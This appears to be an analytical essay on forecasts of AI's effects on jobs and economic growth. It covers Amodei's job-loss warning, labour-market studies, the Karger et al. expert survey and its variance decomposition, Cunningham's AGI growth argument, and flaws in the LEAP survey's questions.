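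The forecast's figures for job losses and unemployment are also hard to reconcile. American unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June 2026. Even if everyone who lost a job stayed unemployed, losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would raise the rate to 10 per cent only if all such jobs had employed nearly 12 per cent of the labour force. To raise it to 20 per cent, they would have to have employed nearly a third. The upper end of the forecast therefore probably requires large losses among experienced or manual workers as well, and half the entry-level jobs could disappear without unemployment reaching even 10 per cent.

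Amodei has since described the effect on jobs in different ways. According to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in January 2026. In May he described workers concentrating on the 10 per cent of a job that AI can't do and becoming ten times as productive. In June he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

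Amodei's optimistic and pessimistic remarks can be reconciled as descriptions of an earlier and a later stage of the same process. In March 2025 he had already told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would make people more productive as long as some parts of their job still needed them, and that AI would eventually take over those parts too. The timing of the shift between these stages is therefore important, but he has not given a separate date for it.

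### Four ways to lose entry-level work

If a bank with 100 junior analysts loses 20 a year and hires only ten replacements, it will have 50 analysts after five years. It will have cut half the posts without layoffs, and the people affected will be graduates who never received an offer. If the bank instead keeps all 100 analysts but has them check AI reports rather than write their own, everyone's duties change but no posts are lost. If it dismisses 50 analysts because it lost a large client but tells investors that AI made them unnecessary, a count of layoffs attributed to AI will wrongly include those 50 jobs.

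Axios's article mixes several of these. It lists 6,000 layoffs at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at the security company CrowdStrike as signs that the forecast was coming true. It includes a statement about AI from only CrowdStrike, which said AI was "reshaping every industry" but didn't claim that AI now did the work of the 500. Employers have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in layoffs. Shareholders may prefer to hear that the cause was technology rather than weak sales, while customers and remaining staff may dislike that explanation. The tally of more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026 relies on employers' own explanations.

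Companies leave much less of a record when they decide not to hire. Axios reports that it asks its own managers to explain why AI won't do a job before they can fill it, and that CEOs everywhere are privately considering the same thing. Anthropic's interviews with companies that use Claude suggest a similar pattern, but they can't show how common it is at other companies.

The change in duties is clearest in software. According to Woodruff, the November version of Chen and Stratton's study found that firms' labour on coding fell by 23 per cent after they adopted agents, while their labour on review rose by 43 per cent. The August version found no effect on the firms' total employment and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent. For engineers alone, it ruled out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent, so a moderate loss of engineering jobs remains possible.

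### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence for Amodei's warning is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. Using American payroll records, they found that since companies began using generative AI widely, there had been a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall.

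The 13 per cent figure is a relative decline, which is easy to miss when people quote it. It could mean that employment fell by 6 per cent in exposed occupations while it grew by 8 per cent elsewhere. It could also mean that employment stayed flat in exposed occupations while it grew by 15 per cent elsewhere, with no net loss of jobs. The Stanford team compared workers within the same firms, which helps to exclude explanations such as a bad year for technology companies, but payroll data don't include whether a firm uses AI.

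If AI caused the decline, employment should have fallen further at firms that adopted it. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, matched Danish surveys about chatbots with official records of earnings and hours. It found effects close to zero for both workers and workplaces that had adopted the tools. This is good evidence that chatbots were not behind a general fall in young people's employment at the time. It is weaker evidence about the agents of 2026, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones.

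Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found signs of both patterns in American data in July 2026. According to Lichtenberg, unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers, but hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs had softened over the previous year. Both can be true because a graduate who fails to find work as an analyst and takes a job in a café counts as employed. So does one who stays in a first job longer than planned, and a graduate who returns to university may not count as part of the labour force.

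McCrory's results contradict the idea that AI was already replacing office workers on a large scale by mid-2026, but not a forecast that runs until 2030. The Stanford result doesn't confirm that forecast either, since a relative decline of 13 per cent in one age group is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

### Official definitions of a job lost to AI

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers announcing mass layoffs whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason and, if so, which technology was involved. This covers only layoffs large enough to require a notice, and the employer decides what counts as a reason.

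In November 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a broader rule, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would make large employers report layoffs "substantially due to" AI replacing or automating the work, positions left unfilled for that reason, people hired because of AI, and people being retrained. In the bank example, the bill would cover the graduates who received no offer only if the bank reported AI as the reason.

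People would still disagree about what "substantially" means. Suppose a company's sales fall by a fifth, and it buys a customer-service chatbot to save money and dismisses 30 of its 100 agents. Without the chatbot, it would have dismissed 20. The number of jobs lost to AI could be ten, counting only the additional dismissals, or 30, because the chatbot took over all those agents' calls. Requiring employers to estimate how many people they would have kept without AI would be clearer, though they would be guessing. Neither rule would count a translator whose clients stop sending her work, since she has no employer to report it.

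### Judging a forecast that is also a warning

Defenders of the code forecast can accurately cite Anthropic, while critics can accurately cite the large number of programmers still in work. Amodei can fairly object to critics who thought he was predicting mass redundancy, because he went straight on to mention the tasks programmers would still have. But his original answer did not limit the forecast to "some places". He added that qualification after the deadline, when he already knew which places had met it.

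Amodei intended his jobs forecast partly to change the outcome it predicted. He told Axios that he was speaking out to get governments and other AI companies to prepare, and that workers are "already a little bit better off" if somebody has warned them. If governments prepare well and unemployment stays low, the warning may have been useful even though the predicted outcome never happened.

A warning can also be worth acting on even if it is imprecise. Suppose preparing for mass unemployment costs a government $1 billion and would save it $25 billion if the crisis came. Preparing makes sense if the chance of a crisis is above 4 per cent, and the exact year matters little. But the government needs to know whether the chance is nearer 1 per cent or 10, and it can't learn that from a warning that a crisis "could" happen. Vague warnings also become less useful when repeated, since nobody can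 tell whether the last one was a false alarm.

Amodei said critics had told him, "You're just hyping it up." He does benefit when customers and investors believe that his product can replace workers. But he also proposed a tax of perhaps 3 per cent on AI companies' revenue from their models, which he pointed out was against his financial interest. Neither fact is much evidence about unemployment in 2030. It is more reassuring that Anthropic's own head of economics publicly disagreed with him, citing data.

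Amodei could have kept the urgency and made the forecast checkable by giving, say, a one-in-four chance that official American unemployment would exceed 10 per cent in any month before June 2030. McCrory came closer in July 2026 when, as Lichtenberg reports, he predicted that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. His forecast has a date and refers to a published statistic, but if unemployment rises by July 2027, he and Amodei could still disagree about whether AI caused it.

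## How much of the disagreement is about definitions

If forecasters disagree about AI mainly because they use the same words for different things, their forecasts should converge once they share a description of the system. Karger and colleagues came closest to testing this. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they gave five groups of people the same three descriptions of AI in 2030 and asked what would happen to the American economy under each. The answers still differed widely. Most of the disagreement was about what capable AI would do to the economy, and very little about how likely such AI was.

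Everyone in the survey saw the same descriptions, so it can show only how much disagreement remains when people read the same words. To show how much disagreement the descriptions removed, the survey would have needed a comparison group that saw only the term "AGI".

### Three versions of 2030

The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Karger and colleagues had contacted nearly 4,900 experts, so those who took part were a small and possibly unusual minority. The survey took eight hours on average.

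| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | years of research take months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | half of those that take a person a day | almost all of those that take five days | better than every freelance engineer |
| Robots | unload the dishwasher in some homes | do the dishes as fast as a person | help in any home or factory |
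| Average probability, economists | 38.6 per cent | 47.4 per cent | 14.0 per cent |
| Yearly growth to 2030, median economist | 2.0 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 3.3 per cent |

An ability counted only if an AI system could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. This specifies cost and reliability, two of the things that "AI can do most work" leaves open. Karger and colleagues deliberately left out adoption, and reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing organisations could delay its use. The scenarios therefore describe capability, and each forecaster had to judge how far deployment and economic impact would follow.

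The next table gives median forecasts for the middle of the century. It groups the people from AI companies with the policy researchers, as Karger and colleagues do in most of their results.

| | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | The same, if progress is rapid | Labour-force participation, 2050 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 per cent | 3.5 per cent | 58.3 per cent | 55.0 per cent |
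| AI experts | 3.0 per cent | 5.3 per cent | 60.0 per cent | 54.0 per cent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 58.2 per cent | 54.6 per cent |
| Public | 2.8 per cent | 4.5 per cent | 60.0 per cent | 57.7 per cent |

Economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61 per cent chance, yet their overall growth forecast was barely above the recent American average of 2.4 per cent. Karger and colleagues found that the economists' most common explanation was slow and uneven adoption. Economists pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

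The economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress imply an economy about 25 per cent larger in 2050 than their overall forecast does. That is a large gain, but no group's median forecast was close to the 30 per cent annual growth in the explosive-growth models.

Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was about 62 per cent at the time of the survey. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million "lost jobs" to AI under rapid progress. They took the difference between the economists' 2050 participation forecasts, 55.0 per cent in the rapid scenario and 59.2 per cent in the slow one, and applied it to 270 million adults, which gives about 11 million before rounding down. The term "lost jobs" is too narrow, because the calculation counts people who leave the labour force for any reason, including those who retire early because their shares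 in AI companies have done well.

### Splitting the spread into four parts

Karger and colleagues measured the spread of possible outcomes using variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They then divided that variance among its sources to find out what the economists disagreed about.

Each respondent forecast the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth, once overall and once assuming rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each set of forecasts.

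Karger and colleagues had not asked for full ranges under slow and moderate progress, so they merged those two scenarios and inferred the ranges from respondents' other answers. An economist who gives rapid progress a one in ten chance, and expects growth of 3.5 per cent if it happens and 2.5 per cent overall, must expect about 2.4 per cent otherwise. The same reasoning gives the spread. No curve could fit some respondents' other answers, so they dropped those cases.

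They then pooled the curves. To draw one possible future from the pool, you would pick a scenario, then a forecaster who gave it some chance, then an outcome from that forecaster's curve. Each step adds variation, which comes from four sources in all.

| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | Growth to 2030 | Growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7 per cent | 75.3 per cent | 56.7 per cent |
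| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1 per cent | 19.4 per cent | 39.7 per cent |
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 per cent | 5.0 per cent | 3.5 per cent |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

About 84 per cent of the spread in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists accounts for the other 16.4 per cent, and nearly all of that is about what would happen in a given scenario.

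Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance and expects growth of 8 per cent if it happens and 2 per cent if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10 per cent chance and expects growth of 6 and 2.4 per cent in the same two cases. The disagreement about likelihood accounts for 11 per cent of the variance, and the disagreement about outcomes for 3 per cent. Among the real economists, disagreement about outcomes accounts for more of the variance than disagreement about likelihood.

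### What the small number means

The economists disagreed about the pace of AI, so the 0.3 per cent is not evidence of near-agreement on it. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. For slow progress, the middle half of the answers ranged from 17 to 60 per cent.

The economists' disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress adds little variance because they expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than under the alternatives. The variance depends on the square of this gap, so the same disagreement would have added about a hundred times as much if they had expected a gap of ten points. The result therefore describes people who mostly think that even very capable AI will have moderate effects. Among people who expect explosive growth, the date when such AI arrives would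 matter much more.

An older survey, taken after the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, fits this explanation, though it asked about a far larger effect. Experts thought transformative AI by 2070 was about four times as likely as superforecasters did. They thought AGI was 1.9 times as likely, and their answers imply that they thought growth above 15 per cent was 2.2 times as likely if AGI arrived. So the disagreement was split almost evenly between whether AGI would arrive and what it would do.

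Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI progress. If two economists' growth forecasts differ because one expects slow progress and the other moderate progress, the method counts the difference as disagreement about effects. Correcting for this wouldn't reverse the conclusion, though. The median growth forecasts for those scenarios were only 0.6 points apart, so by a rough calculation, one or two of the 16.1 percentage points would count as disagreement about progress instead.

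Two simpler comparisons, which don't rely on fitted curves, support Karger and colleagues. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median chance forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest. The second comparison is with the expert panel LEAP, which answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but expected growth of 3.0 per cent if it happened, slightly less than the main survey's 3.3. The panel was therefore more confident of rapid progress without expecting larger effects on growth, though this is only suggestive because the panel is a different sample.

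### Cunningham's case that the dispute is about AI

Tom Cunningham, who has worked on the economics of AI, including at OpenAI, reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Karger and colleagues quote him: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought people differed mainly over how fast AI would improve, and less over how quickly firms would adopt it or how well it could replace human services. On this view, Acemoglu and the theorists of explosive growth could agree on much of the economics but have in mind AI systems with different capabilities.

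Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay, responded to the survey. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He then imagines 100 million such systems, each equivalent to a person, with the number doubling every year until the effective labour force doubles every year too. In a standard model where labour receives two-thirds of income, doubling the labour force raises output by 59 per cent even if nobody builds another factory. (Cunningham puts the rise at a third, which understates his own case.)

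He argues that output could grow quickly even with slow adoption, the economists' favourite explanation. If the economy closed only 3.5 per cent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a fixed gap would take about 20 years to halve. But if potential output doubled annually, it would reach 32 times its original level after five years, and actual output would nearly triple. At the 3.5 per cent growth that economists forecast, output would rise by 19 per cent in the same time.

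Cunningham considers the survey's rapid scenario "pretty close" to his definition of AGI, so he finds the economists' moderate forecasts hard to understand. Some people told him that the forecasts were moderate because AGI might raise or lower GDP. He replied that the ranges should then be much wider, especially at the bottom. The survey results support his objection, since the median economist's range for growth to 2030 is 1.0–4.0 per cent overall and 1.2–5.5 per cent under rapid progress, which is wider at the top but not at the bottom.

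He also writes that he is unsure how much of the dispute comes from different definitions of AGI. It could be a lot, because AGI as he defines it differs from the survey's rapid scenario in ways that affect the forecast.

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, while Cunningham's AGI can do all of them. In growth models with weak links, a few tasks that still need people can hold back the whole economy. Cunningham replies that if such a bottleneck exists, AGI has not arrived. That is true under his definition, but it doesn't show that economists were wrong about a scenario that leaves some tasks to people.

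The survey also specified the price and reliability of AI but not the quantity. A million AI workers who each cost as much as a person would add less than 1 per cent to the American labour force. Cunningham starts with 100 million and doubles the number every year. An economist who worries about the supply of chips and electricity may be imagining far fewer, so two people could read the same scenario, accept the same growth model and still give very different forecasts.

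### Different pictures of the same scenario

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that each of their scenarios bundles many abilities. Respondents had to choose the scenario that matched best overall, so one who chose "rapid" might have imagined AI that was brilliant at research but robots that were clumsy, while another imagined both being highly capable. If their growth forecasts differed as a result, the method would count that difference as disagreement about economics.

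They think the problem was limited, because respondents' written explanations were fairly consistent. Those who departed from the description usually assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. A shared misreading can shift the median without creating disagreement. If many economists left the capable robots out of the rapid scenario, their median of 3.5 per cent is a forecast for a weaker kind of AI than the one described.

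The forecasts for 2050 are harder to interpret than those for 2030 because the scenario descriptions stop at 2030. Respondents may differ on whether AI then stays much the same or improves for twenty more years. For labour-force participation, disagreement about outcomes within a scenario accounts for 11.6 per cent of the variance in economists' forecasts for 2030 and 39.7 per cent for 2050. Among AI experts, the 2050 figure is 62 per cent. Some of the increase is probably disagreement about AI after 2030, as Cunningham would expect. The growth forecasts for 2030 are a better test, and they still support Karger and colleagues.

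Even the rule about cost can be read in two ways. In LEAP's version, computing costs must not exceed the salary of a suitable professional in 2025 "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". Suppose an AI takes six minutes to write a report that an analyst paid $50 an hour would write in eight hours. The limit on computing costs is $400 if "the same amount of time" means the analyst's eight hours, but $5 if it means the AI's six minutes.

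A dispute about LEAP's slow scenario is the strongest evidence that people can read one description very differently. In this scenario, AI can plan and book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent, make a three-minute song as good as a record label's, and do any well-defined task that takes a human assistant an hour. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard called this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" and objected that panelists had no option for less progress. With such a demanding minimum, people who expected AI to stagnate might have raised their estimates to fit the scale.

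One of LEAP's researchers replied that "slow" was the best match for any lesser amount of progress, so panelists who expected stagnation could still choose it. The same researcher reported that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard put the chance of it happening by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand, in a comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), an article by the pseudonymous writer titotal. They disagreed this much even though they had read the same page of text, which included rules on cost and reliability.

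Later results suggest that Bouchard's estimate was much too low for at least part of the scenario. The scenario requires AI to handle half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. By early 2026, METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, though METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work. Household robots support Bouchard's case better. Bouchard pointed out that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

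Bouchard's wider complaint still has merit. The "slow" answer combines people who expect AI to stop improving with people who think it has already passed the level that answer describes. Adding a scenario with no progress beyond 2025, and asking separately what current systems can do, would have distinguished the two groups.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's original question about the scenarios had another problem, separate from their descriptions. The institute first reported a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress, but that figure was the share of panelists whom the average expert expected to choose that scenario at the end of 2030. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to win 55 per cent of the vote may have a 90 per cent chance of winning.

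In an example adapted from titotal, a panelist thinks there is a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 per cent to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. If the institute scores her by the square of her error, as titotal reports it does, her best answer is 36 per cent. If it scored her by the size of her error, her best answer would be 20 per cent, even though her belief about AI hadn't changed.

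Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenario descriptions, with no reminder at the end of what was being asked. One superforecaster admitted misreading it, and titotal concludes that nobody can be sure which question the panelists were answering.

The institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP* in late 2025. Its researchers defended the unusual question because it can be scored. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. The researchers also said that the report's main findings rested partly on other evidence, and titotal accepts this. Even so, titotal would ask panelists directly for the probability of each scenario, and then separately for the panel's likely choice. The second question could still be scored.

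Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. This avoids confusing a share of votes with a probability, but the answers still combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. Combining the two is unlikely to change their main result, because the probabilities contribute so little to the variance.

### From definitions to policy advice

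Sarma and colleagues conclude in their RAND report that ambiguous definitions cause some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. They observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates and risks. They don't estimate how much of the disagreement definitions explain, and nobody else seems to have measured it. The 69-year gap in the AI Impacts surveys shows that a change of wording can move a forecast by decades, but Karger and colleagues' results show that much disagreement can remain when the wording is the same.

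The meaning of "AGI" also affects what a government should do about a forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety and security measures respond to what AI systems can do, such as whether they help cyberattackers more than defenders. Programmes for workers can wait for observed effects, such as job losses. A minister who hears "AGI by 2030" should therefore review cyber-defences early if the forecast is about capability. If it is about economic impact, she should also prepare for large changes in employment by 2030.

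The advice also depends on how soon AGI is expected. Some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues write that if these leaders are right, governments would have to radically compress much of their preparation, or events might overtake it. Annual assessments would be too slow, so officials would need to follow several indicators continuously. Investment in innovation should continue regardless of when AGI is expected.

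Sarma and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on events that would make them revise their plans. Their examples include AI completing several-week software projects without help and AI substantially automating more than 50 per cent of AI research. The second still needs a definition, because half of the research could mean half of the hours, experiments or useful results.

Some disagreements about policy would remain even if everyone shared the same definitions and forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently. Similarly, Karger and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the public but only 14 per cent of economists supported a federal job guarantee, although the two groups' overall forecasts for growth and participation were close.

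The economists did expect some policies to work differently if AI advanced quickly. They estimated that help with retraining would raise labour-force participation in 2030 by half a percentage point given their overall expectations for AI, and by a full point if progress was rapid. But Karger and colleagues didn't specify a scenario when they asked which policies people supported, so the answers don't show whether more economists would back a job guarantee if they expected rapid progress.
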